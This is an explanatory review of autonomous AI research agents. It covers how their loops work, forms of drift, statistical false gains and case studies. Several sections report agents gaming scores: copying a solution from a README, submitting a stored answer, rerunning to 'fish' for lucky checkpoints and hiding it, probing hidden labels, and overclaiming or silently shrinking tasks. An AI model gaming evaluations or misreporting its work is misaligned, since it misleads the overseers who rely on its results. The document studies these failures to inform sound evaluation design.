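# Can autonomous AI research agents produce real scientific findings, and when do they drift?

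## How automated research loops work and what drift means

An AI research agent is a large language model connected to tools (such as a code editor, web search and a bank of processors) that carries out steps of scientific research on its own. Given a question or a goal, the agent reads papers, proposes an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment and interprets the result. The most ambitious systems also write the paper. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as a research agent if it chooses its next action without a person in at least one stage of the research.

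It is hard to say how many of the agents' results are true and new, or how often agents wander off the research question, which researchers call drift. A common view is that agents produce real findings when people scope their work tightly, and drift when the scope is loose. Testing that view requires clear definitions of "scope", "drift" and "real finding", because each term covers several different things.

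Machines did research before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this history to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data, and to Adam, a robot of the 2000s that chose its own experiments on yeast genes, ran them and revised its hypotheses. The first language-model systems to cover the whole research process date from 2024, when The AI Scientist went from idea to written machine-learning paper for about $15 a paper. By 2026 some agents were running for weeks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes one that handled the entire post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model (the tuning that follows a model's initial training) over four rounds with no human involvement. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.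 Ding and colleagues point out that robots in Adam's line logged every hypothesis in a form that others could audit, while language-model agents were not guaranteed to do so.

### One turn of the loop

An agent has two parts, the model and the harness. The harness is ordinary software that runs the code the model writes, returns the output, stores files and controls what happens next. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each pairing of harness and model as a separate agent, which makes sense because the same model can behave differently with different tools and memory.

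Most of these agents work in a loop. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, published theirs as a short algorithm, and it makes a good template. Take an invented example. A wildlife group has a small program that names a bird from a ten-second recording, and it gets 81.0% of a set of test recordings right. The group asks an agent to find out why the program makes mistakes and to improve it. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

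1. Propose. The agent reads its log of earlier experiments and suggests a single change, with a reason: wind noise confuses the program, so removing low-pitched sound should help.
2. Implement. It edits the code so that the program ignores everything below 500 hertz.
3. Run. It trains the program again for twenty minutes.
4. Measure. The new version gets 82.3% of the test recordings right.
5. Keep or discard. Since 82.3 beats 81.0, the change stays and 82.3 becomes the number to beat. At 80.9 the agent would have restored the old code.
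6. Record. The agent logs the idea, the change and the score, including for ideas that failed, and starts again.

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaster*, a software framework for research agents, write the keep-or-discard step as a formula. If g(q, a) is the score of candidate a on question q, the loop always holds on to

a* = arg max g(q, a), taken over every candidate tried so far.

This is hill-climbing, which keeps a change if it raises the score and undoes it if the score falls. The search ends when no single change helps, and that result may not be the best one possible. An improvement that takes two changes, such as a bigger network that first needs a slower learning rate, is missed if the first change lowers the score. Safdar and Saadeldin observed an agent run roughly a hundred experiments on an image-recognition network over ten weeks. They attribute most of its tendency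 to make small, safe changes to this rule and the rest to the model. Their explanation is tentative because they had only one run and no comparison run with a different rule.

[Correction: the last sentence above should read "They had one run and no comparison run with a different rule, so this is an interpretation, not a tested result."]

Chance affects the measuring step. Training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed, so the same bird program might score 80.4% with one seed and 82.0% with another. A gain of 1.3 points from a single run is therefore very little evidence of a real improvement. Running both versions again with new seeds makes the comparison more reliable but takes more computing time. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which uses agents to study robot navigation, runs one seed first and adds two more only if the result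 looks promising.

The run record is everything a run leaves behind, including logs, code, data and the final report. Zhu and colleagues compare it to a laboratory notebook. An outsider can use the record to check the report against what the agent did. The agent also uses it as memory, so a mistake in the log can steer later experiments.

### Scope is four choices

Zhu and colleagues define a research problem by its question, what the agent may change, the tools it can use, an external evaluation, and a budget with a stopping rule. If tools count as part of what the agent may do, people have four choices to make, and they can set each one strictly or loosely.

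People usually choose the research question. In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) observe that most systems start from a problem whose variables and objective someone has already fixed, and that models do much worse when progress requires changing the problem itself. In their December 2026 review, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues expect people to remain central to framing problems.

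A research task can have a well-defined question without a well-defined measure of success. Fei and colleagues built 100 tasks from published papers, and each gave the agent the state of knowledge and an unresolved puzzle. Thirty tasks also included a number to improve. The other seventy did not, so the agent could not learn from the environment whether it was getting closer to solving the puzzle.

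An agent can have a broad research topic but narrow limits on what it may change. Zhang and colleagues fixed the robot's sensor, the simulated physics and the evaluation, and let the agent change the training method, the reward and most settings. Fixing the evaluation matters most here, because an agent that can edit the test can raise its score without improving anything.

Either a person or the agent has to end the run. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a project that evolves interpretable prediction models, has instructions to continue until a person stops it. Fei and colleagues let the agent end the run by submitting its report. Letting the agent decide is risky because it can stop right after a lucky result.

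| Task | Question | Measure | What the agent may change | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and Saadeldin | People | People | Settings, later also code, one variable at a time | People |
| *Agentic-imodels* | People | People | Model code | People |
| Fei and colleagues, 30 tasks with a target | People | People | Any method it can run | Agent or budget |
| Fei and colleagues, 70 open-ended tasks | People | Agent | Any method it can run | Agent or budget |

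The last two rows don't isolate the effect of a fixed measure, because tasks with a computable target cluster in certain fields and certain kinds of contribution. Fei and colleagues decline to compare the two groups for that reason. The same problem affects much of the evidence on scope, since tightly scoped tasks also tend to involve different science from loosely scoped ones.

### Four forms of drift

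*Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language-model agents, defines goal drift as a tendency to depart over time from the goal in the instructions. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives an example from research, in which an agent sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and, through steps that each seem reasonable, ends up benchmarking prompts.

An agent can change its question without drifting. If the bird agent finds that half the test recordings are mislabeled, it should say so and work on the labels. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* distinguishes drift from a justified change by whether the agent was responding to accumulated evidence that the question was badly posed or merely choosing what was convenient given where the search had already gone.

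Polishing means refining the current best configuration when the task was to test a hypothesis. The bird agent tries fourteen cut-off frequencies for its filter and never checks whether wind caused the errors. Zhang and colleagues saw an earlier version of their own loop start doing this. The same refinement would not be drift if the request had been only for a higher score.

Agents also forget instructions. The brief tells the bird agent to keep test recordings out of the training data, but by the fortieth experiment the agent has mixed them in. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to take an idea to a finished paper with agents. Their coding agent made up settings that the plan had already specified. At the writing stage, the agent relied on recent files and overlooked the original idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no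 motivation.

Agents may drift because of earlier text they read, as well as earlier text they forget. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a simulated hedge fund. The models kept to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it after reading the history of a weaker agent that had drifted. The experiment involved trading rather than research, but a research agent also begins each turn by reading what came before.

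Third, the agent may shrink the task without saying so. For example, an agent asked to identify 200 species might train on only the 20 most common and report that the method works. One of Trehan and Chopra's projects required combining a model that predicts its environment with a planner that searches through possible actions. After completing 1% of the training steps, the agent hit its computing limits and replaced the design with a simpler standard method, which it described as "aligned with cutting edge ML research".

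Overclaiming differs from drift because it can happen even when an agent sticks to its original question. After a single 1.3-point gain, the bird agent announces that wind is the main obstacle to identifying birds. Trehan and Chopra's agents declared success after clear failures, which the researchers attribute partly to a review step that read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. Their four attempts show that these problems happen, but are far too few to estimate how often.

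### What a real finding has to satisfy

Suppose the wind filter keeps its lead. It counts as a real finding only if four things hold.

The effect must reappear when someone repeats the experiment with new seeds and preferably new recordings. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a scoring scheme for discovery agents, gives points for validation data not used to choose the hypothesis, and for criteria the agent set before seeing the new results. Pre-registration means stating predictions, and what would refute them, in advance.

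The explanation must also be right. Dropping low-pitched sound makes each input smaller, so the bird program gets through more training in its twenty minutes, and that alone could produce the gain. Repeating the experiment would not show which explanation is right. Comparing windy with still recordings would help, because the improvement should be concentrated in the windy ones if wind was the problem.

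The result should be new. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports that most systems check this by searching the literature and asking a language model whether anything is too similar. It adds that even experts find novelty hard to judge and often disagree about what it means.

The result must also matter, and no formula can determine whether it does. King still considers human scientists better at choosing questions that are important and not merely tractable.

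Studies of research agents usually test one or two of these conditions. A fixed score can show that an effect repeats but not what causes it, and a reviewer who reads only the paper can judge its importance but not whether the experiment works. Many systems also don't provide the evidence needed to check the other conditions. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined in detail, 20 released code, but only 9 released the seeds or run traces needed to reproduce a result, and only 9 reported any check on novelty.

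Ding and colleagues also looked for an outside check, a test of the result that the agent does not control, such as a laboratory measurement or an independent proof checker. Nine systems fed their results back into the next step, but an outside check decided what came next in only one of them, CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents. The count is rough because a second coder, working from abstracts, agreed with the first on a system's level of autonomy only half the time.

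## How a score can rise without a real finding

After a month, the bird agent's logged accuracy might have risen from 81.0% to 82.6%. Luck alone could produce the whole increase if the agent tried enough changes. Statisticians can calculate how large a false gain to expect and use the same calculation to identify which extra tests would expose it. Gains that come from exploiting the scoring method are harder to catch, because they persist no matter how many times the test is repeated.

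### The best of many runs

Suppose the wildlife group trains its program for longer, so that repeat runs of one version vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (The standard deviation, s, measures spread. About two-thirds of runs land within s of the average.) Suppose too that every change the agent tries is worthless. Each score is then a random draw from a bell curve centered on 81.0%, and the agent keeps the highest. The expected lead of the best run grows with the number of runs:

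| Number of runs | Lead of the best run over the average | Lead if s = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2s | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 1.9s | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.5s | 1.3 points |
| 700 | 3.1s | 1.6 points |

After 700 worthless experiments, the agent would report a score of about 82.6%. Its log would also look like progress, with about six successive record scores, each with a plausible explanation.

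The group can check the gain by rerunning the winning version with three fresh seeds. The new scores should average about 81.0%, give or take 0.3 points, whether the winner came from 20 runs or from 700. The group has to leave the original score out of that average, because including it would preserve a quarter of the false gain.

A record set by luck also makes the loop reject good ideas. If 20 worthless runs have raised the record to 81.9%, a change that adds a real 0.5 points will beat it only with luck, about one time in five.

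Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured this effect in a loop similar to the research loop, in which software rewrites an agent's prompts and stored skills but leaves the underlying model unchanged. They retested every version produced in eight runs of each of two methods on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, using eight attempts per task instead of the loop's one. The loops had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. On retesting, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

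Some of the proposed changes did help. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested 100 candidate skills on ten new tasks, 16 times each. Choosing the best skill for each task raised the success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. Luck would have produced most of that rise even if all 100 skills had been equally good, but it could not explain a little over 3 percentage points.

How many runs would settle whether a gain is real? Zeng and colleagues use a standard formula for comparing two methods:

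N ≥ 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

N is the number of runs of each method, and Δ is the true difference between the methods. σ is the noise from testing one finished product repeatedly, and τ is the variation between products when the same method is run again from the start. The constant 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two versions of the bird program, with total noise of 0.5 points, detecting a 1.3-point gain takes 3 runs of each version, and detecting a 0.5-point gain takes 16.

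Across 171 published results from nine papers, Zeng and colleagues found a median lead of 3.4 points over the strongest competitor. None of the results included an estimate of variance. Confirming a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 runs per method. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and warned that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

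Some agents already check for noise. *The Life of a Negative Result*, a blog essay on long optimization runs by the company Prime Intellect, reports that in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise before trusting any result. Those runs clustered near the top of the leaderboard, though stronger models may simply be better at both optimizing and measuring noise.

The table overstates the danger when an agent's experiments resemble each other. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) corrected for the number of attempts inside an automated search for trading strategies, and found that the number of independent strategies was far smaller than the number of trials. If 700 trials amounted to 50 independent ones, the expected false lead would be about 2.2s instead of 3.1s. The paper also found that a simple stopping rule reached the same outcome with about a twelfth of the trials.

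Deciding when to stop a test based on the results so far increases false positives. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), on agents that improve robot-control programs, includes a simulation of this problem. The system compares a new program with the current best after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, and promotes the new one at the first significant result. When the new program was no better, the system still promoted it 16% of the time, about three times the intended rate.

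"Anytime-valid" tests allow repeated looks without this penalty. One type works like a bet that the new program is better, at odds that would be fair if it were not. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The agent can therefore check after every trial and promote the program once $1 has grown to $20. In the simulation, two such tests kept false promotions below 1% and detected a true 8-point improvement 61% and 86% of the time.

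### How many hits are true

A threshold for significance limits how often a worthless idea passes. People reading an agent's results want to know something different, which is how many of the ideas that passed are any good. That depends on how good the ideas were to begin with:

share of hits that are true = (p × power) / (p × power + (1 − p) × α)

Here p is the share of proposed ideas that work, power is the chance that a working idea passes the test, and α is the chance that a worthless one passes. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. John Ioannidis made it well known in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), an essay mainly about medical research, where he wrote it in terms of odds.

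Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 5% help, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate:

| | Ideas that help | Worthless ideas | Share that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Pass one test | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Pass a second, independent test | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |

More than half of the first-round hits are false even though the agent followed the usual statistical rules. The second test adds less than 9% to the number of experiments, because only about 88 ideas need it. However, eight working ideas fail it by bad luck and are lost.

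Better ideas help a great deal: if 20% of proposals worked, 80% of hits would be true after a single test. Weak tests lower the share of hits that are true. With power of 20%, which is realistic for a small effect and a single run, that share drops from 46% in the original example to 17%.

In the worst case, a working idea is no more likely to pass than a worthless one. The formula then gives p, so the accepted ideas are no more likely to work than the full set tested. Zeng and colleagues found roughly this on Terminal-Bench. When they tried two candidate skills once each and chose the one with the higher score, they picked the better skill 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better. These results cover eleven tasks. The researchers leave open whether the problem extends to loops that improve a program whose score is repeatable, where noise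 is lower and other groups have reported steady gains.

### One test set, many experiments

The 93% figure assumes the second test is independent of the first. In a research loop it often isn't, because the agent runs both tests on the same data. Fresh seeds remove luck in training, but not in which recordings ended up in the test set. If a program is right 81% of the time, its score on 1,000 test recordings has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. A version that happens to suit those recordings will suit them again on every rerun.

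Researchers normally guard against this with held-out data, which the program never sees in training. The usual guarantee applies only if the program is finished before anyone looks at the score. A research agent checks the score after every experiment and uses it to choose the next one, so information about the test set gradually leaks into the program.

*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes an extreme case. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The sheets average 50%, and the best scores about 54%. The agent then discards every sheet that scored below 50% and answers each question by majority vote among the rest. The new sheet scores about 57%, because the remaining sheets are, on average, right slightly more than half the time on this test, and the vote combines their small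 advantages. With 1,000 random sheets, the vote would score about 71%, while the best single sheet would still score only about 55%. On new questions, all these methods would average 50%.

A research agent can produce a similar effect unintentionally by keeping changes that raise the score and discarding the others, especially when it combines many small changes.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is for the leaderboard to report a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat the old best. The random sheets would almost never clear the margin, so the agent couldn't tell which ones scored above 50%. But in ordinary research, the agent would also get no feedback on real improvements smaller than the margin.

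Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The agent can use the training data freely, but only a separate program can access the held-out data. When the agent requests a score, the program computes it on both sets. If the two scores roughly agree, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Only overfitting uses up the budget, so one held-out set can support far more requests than it could if the agent saw every held-out score.

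The simplest protection is a second held-out set that nobody uses until the search ends. Data from a later period is an even harder test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that gains over the starting code shrank by two-thirds on data from a later year than the one the agents had tuned on. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, since the world can also change between years.

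### Raising the number without doing the work

Repeating a test filters out most worthless ideas that passed by luck, but not those that exploit a flaw in the scoring, because the flaw is present every time. If 10 of the worthless ideas among the 1,000 exploited such a flaw and therefore always passed, only 72% of the hits would be true after the second test, and further repeats would not raise that figure.

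Zeng and colleagues found evidence that such flaws explain many of the largest gains in their field. They examined results on twelve benchmarks, where some reported gains were 10 to 40 points, too large to be noise. For each, they picked the rule in the evolved instructions that seemed most responsible and added only that rule to the original agent. That rule, a single sentence, recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It typically told the agent to use the only answer format the grader credited, or exploited a version of the test that differed from the official one. When the researchers fixed the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

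A gain well above the noise is less likely to be luck, but it should be checked more closely for shortcuts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* found that the highest-scoring runs broke the task's rules disproportionately often, and it recommends auditing runs before ranking them.

Two run records from Fei and colleagues show this happening in research tasks. In the first, the agent had to learn from example data how to solve families of differential equations, and it was scored on its error on new inputs. The README file, which described the task, happened to include the exact solution of one equation. The agent submitted that formula without opening the training data or fitting a model, and its error was close to zero. For another equation, it derived the answer from the stated starting conditions using a known method, again without the data.

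The mathematics was correct and would have satisfied someone who only wanted the solution. But the task was to learn a method from data, and the submission contained none. The benchmark's designers share some of the blame because they left the answer in the README.

The second task came from quantum computing, where errors constantly disturb stored information. The agent had to search for the pattern of adjustments to an error-correcting code that left the fewest errors. It wrote a program that could do this search, but by default the program returned a stored answer instead. The grader never switched on the setting needed to run the search. The agent described all this openly in the program's documentation.

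This case is less clear-cut because the stored answer seems to have come from a genuine search in an earlier session, so it may well have been sound. But the grader scored a lookup of that answer. A reviewer who saw working search code and a good answer would have assumed that the code had produced the answer. Fei and colleagues judged both submissions invalid.

Agents can also game a score by engineering lucky results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, saw this in InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a new machine-learning technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to beat a strong existing post-training method. For comparison, they used SDPO, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

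Both agents struggled and began repeating almost identical training runs. They then submitted the best result for each dataset, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of numerical errors in agents' papers. This inflates a score more than choosing the best run overall. If 20 runs differ only by noise of 0.5 points on each of four datasets, choosing the run with the best average adds about 0.5 points to the average score, while choosing the best result for each dataset adds 0.9.

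The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved partway through training). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report omitted them.

Little of the apparent improvement remained after correction. Fable 5's technique had no real benefit. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of Sol's technique that followed the rules achieved 15% of that gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

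InnovationEval shows that an agent can understand the statistics of selection and use them to produce a better-looking number. It has so far used only one target technique and a handful of models, so it can't show how often agents do this. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest score in the evaluation, but Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to the model's memorization of SDPO. The model's report did not mention SDPO, so a reader could have mistaken a partial copy for a discovery.

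### Designing the objective

People who set up a research loop can prevent some of these problems by keeping the scoring code, the test data and the choice of seeds out of the agent's control. Zhang and colleagues list changing the seeds and narrowing the validation data as known ways to game a single score. The baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out that an adaptive loop can almost always raise a validation score on a weak baseline, so a gain over a badly tuned program is poor evidence of a discovery.

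An agent that can rewrite the model, the training procedure and the data processing has more ways to find something useful, and it still can't alter the test. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) similarly found, from a loop of 1,197 experiments, that such loops are useful when the environment controls the measure, each trial uses limited resources and results come back quickly enough to guide later proposals.

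Guiding the search and certifying the result are separate jobs, and a single score does both badly. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) borrows a solution from fuzz testing, in which software engineers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to find bugs. Fuzz testing guides the search with an easily computed measure of how much of the code each input reaches, then uses a protected check to decide whether anything counts as a bug. In a research loop, the score that guides the search can be quick and noisy, and it can reward partial progress, because nobody treats it as proof.

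For the bird program, the group might let the agent see its score on 1,000 recordings after every experiment and keep another 1,000, from a different season, where the agent can't read them. When the search ends, the group picks one version, retrains it with new random seeds and tests it once on the second set. The group also deletes any stored results and runs the submission from scratch, a check that would have exposed the quantum-computing shortcut. To judge how much of the version's lead could come from choosing the best of many, the group needs the full count of experiments, including abandoned ones.

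None of this catches an agent that earns an honest score by a method that doesn't answer the question. If the group wants explanations as well as accuracy, it could add a reward for each hypothesis the agent tests, but the agent could then split one hypothesis into ten trivial ones. Fei and colleagues argue from their run records that adding a score "just creates a new target to game". In their open-ended tasks, agents often replaced the measure the question required with one they could satisfy. In tasks with a set measure, agents raised the number without doing the intended work.

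Extra measures can still help, since each one may close a known shortcut, as the repaired benchmarks did. But people can only close the shortcuts they have noticed. Fei and colleagues recommend checking, from outside the run, whether the method supports the conclusion. If the agent sees the verdict and can try again until it passes, that check becomes one more score, so the group should give its verdict only after the run has ended.

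## Loops that improve a fixed score

The simplest research loops give an agent one program to change and one number to improve. The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It trains a small language model on a single graphics processor. It has three main files. The agent can rewrite any part of the first, which holds the model and the training procedure in about 630 lines of code. People edit the second, which contains the agent's instructions. Nobody changes the third, which prepares the data and computes the score.

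Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes and then measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. The agent keeps only the changes that lower this number. Karpathy wrote in the announcement, which the website Garry's List quotes, that the agent accumulates changes "as it finds better settings". The fixed time makes very different changes comparable, but it also lets a change improve the score just by making the code run faster on that processor.

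The most frequently repeated figures about autoresearch come from a longer run and are second-hand. According to Verdent, a software company relaying a report by the news site VentureBeat, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements that worked together. These improvements cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Only 576 five-minute experiments fit in two days if run one at a time, so the run must have used more than one processor, used shorter experiments or taken longer than two days.

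If all 700 experiments were worthless, luck alone would still produce about six record scores. Twenty is well above that, although a few of the 20 could still be worthless. Training a model to GPT-2's level also takes far more computing than one five-minute experiment, so the changes together seem to carry over to a bigger training run. The training time with all the changes combined doesn't show how many of them carried over individually, why they helped, or whether they were new.

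### More agents, longer runs

Prime Intellect tried something similar on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target score as quickly as possible. The contest's optimizer track counts training steps instead of time. Its entrants can change the rule that adjusts the model's weights, along with schedules, starting weights and some settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports that over two weeks, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The two agents together used about 14,000 hours of processor time.

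Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* presents a later round of 153 runs by 18 models, with several runs per model and up to eight days for each. The best result on the accompanying leaderboard, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, is 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5. The agent had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, so about half of its improvement on the 3,290-step starting point came after the first day. People had improved too, and Plushcap's summary of the project, also titled *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, gives a claimed human record of 2,600 steps.

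The leaderboard lists only the best validated result for each model and harness, so it doesn't show how much identical runs differ. With 153 runs and 18 models, each model had eight or nine attempts on average, so a typical run would do worse than the listed result. The winning optimizer can still be a real improvement, even if the search that found it was lucky. The spread matters more to someone who can do only one run or who wants to compare agents. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with one harness and 2,974 with another, and the best scores alone can't show whether the harness or luck caused the difference.

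### An open problem with a computable score

Agents have also worked on problems where people had no good method to tune. One is weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model with only a less capable one as its teacher. AI safety researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6.

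The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters labeled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to use those labels to train a model with 4 billion. The score is the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy of the new method − accuracy of the weak teacher) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak teacher)

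If the teacher gets 60% right and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

That comparison favors the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents searched freely for new ones and could submit unlimited predictions to the server that held the correct answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a tuning set. Testing the methods on other data gives better evidence. The best method also worked for judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems after the researchers readjusted its settings, without changing its design. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on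 code. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one simple way of eliciting the larger model's preferences, and they suspect that it didn't get enough out of the model.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

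- On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often the correct one and used that as a shortcut.
- On coding problems, they ran the solutions to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong model.
- To discover a hidden label, they changed one prediction, left the others alone and checked whether the score rose. They saved this trick for the five examples they were least sure about.
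- In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, picked the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.

Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With any looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and did the same things. Testing on a different kind of data, the usual remedy, also failed for mathematics and coding, because the shortcuts worked there too. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat data and used mathematics and coding only to test whether methods transferred.

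In this project, people fixed the question, the data and the measure, but not how the agents worked. In early development runs, agents that had to follow a set sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, which tended to run a small test of an idea before committing to it. But some direction helped. Nine agents that each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction improved faster and ended with higher scores than nine with no assigned directions, which soon crowded into a few approaches. Each condition had only one team, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. Fixing the measure seems to have been compatible with giving the agents a lot of freedom over method.

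A follow-up used several scores at once, which makes it harder for an agent to score well by damaging something nobody measures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviors they targeted, and the best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the tests are only proxies for how models behave in the world, and that the researchers did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training.

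### Beating published papers

A published paper can give an agent data, code and a score to beat. Early in 2026, agents did badly at beating such scores. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five tasks from papers that major conferences had highlighted in 2025. It kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods, but removed the method that each paper had introduced. An agent running on GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of model use to beat the best older method.

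The agent succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. That run was on a task about explaining predictions from time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one measure, better than both the older method (0.448) and the paper's own method (0.463), but it did worse than the older method on the second measure.

Runs with identical instructions produced very different results. On a task that required a model to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, accuracy over three runs averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 37 points. The best run reached 80%, below the older method's 87%. Progress usually stalled after about nine hours, so extra time didn't help.

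Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the central idea of the missing method. On two tasks it built a working version, but neither version beat the older methods. On another, it designed a generator of artificial training data that never produced any data. These results suggest that the agent struggled more with carrying out experiments than with choosing ideas, but it wasn't inventive either. In more than 20 runs on the task about learning new categories, it always proposed the same basic recipe under different names.

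By September, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had reported that *ScientistTwo*, a system from Google, beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems from recent machine-learning conferences. The system starts from a paper and its code, lists weaknesses in the method and proposes fixes. It tries up to eight ideas over four rounds, first on part of the benchmark and then on all of it. It then removes components of the best idea one at a time to see which ones matter (ablation). Finally, it writes a paper and runs extra experiments in response to an AI reviewer.

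Better models explain only part of the jump from 1 in 15 to 86 in 107. ScientistTwo ran for two to three days per problem and cost an average of $3,765 including computing, while the GPT-5 agent had $10 for model use. ScientistTwo could also build on the published method, which already worked, while the GPT-5 agent had to find a replacement. But ScientistTwo's task was harder in one respect, because it had to beat the paper itself and not just earlier methods.

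The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few large gains pulled up the average. Percentages like these also depend heavily on the measure. In one example, the system developed a way to detect images unlike those a model had trained on. The new method reduced the share of such images missed from 3.76% to 2.17%, a relative improvement of 42%, while a broader accuracy score rose from 99.30 to 99.56, an improvement of 0.3%.

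Selection may also inflate the gains. The system tests its ideas on the full benchmark, adjusts the promising ones and picks the best, and the paper then reports results on that same benchmark.

### What the four audits checked

Nam and colleagues themselves ran four audits on the papers from one conference, ICML 2026, following a procedure from an earlier system. They compared the full system with a version that lacked its error-correcting agents.

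| Audit | What it compares | Without correction | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Reported results with a rerun of the code | 50 of 50 papers match | 49 of 49 match |
| Rules | The code with the task's rules | 1 of 50 breaks them | 0 of 49 |
| References | Citations with real publications | 19 of 1,840 are false | 0 of 1,814 |
| Method | The paper's description with the code | 39 of 50 papers match | 49 of 49 match |

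The biggest problem found in the method audit was that, before correction, 11 of 50 papers described something different from what the code did. The system fixed this by having one agent compare the description with the code and another rewrite the description. The one paper that broke the rules was dropped. The perfect final result is less impressive than it looks because the system had already corrected its papers against much the same checks as the audit's.

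In *ScientistOne* (2026), which introduced the procedure, people verified the problems flagged by the audits of scores, rules and references. The paper also found that checks relying on a language model's judgment are somewhat noisy.

The four audits make it much less likely that a paper contains invented numbers, but none of them tests whether a gain would hold up with new seeds or new data. Rerunning the same code with the same seed can reproduce a lucky score exactly, so a paper can pass all four audits and still report a gain that is only noise.

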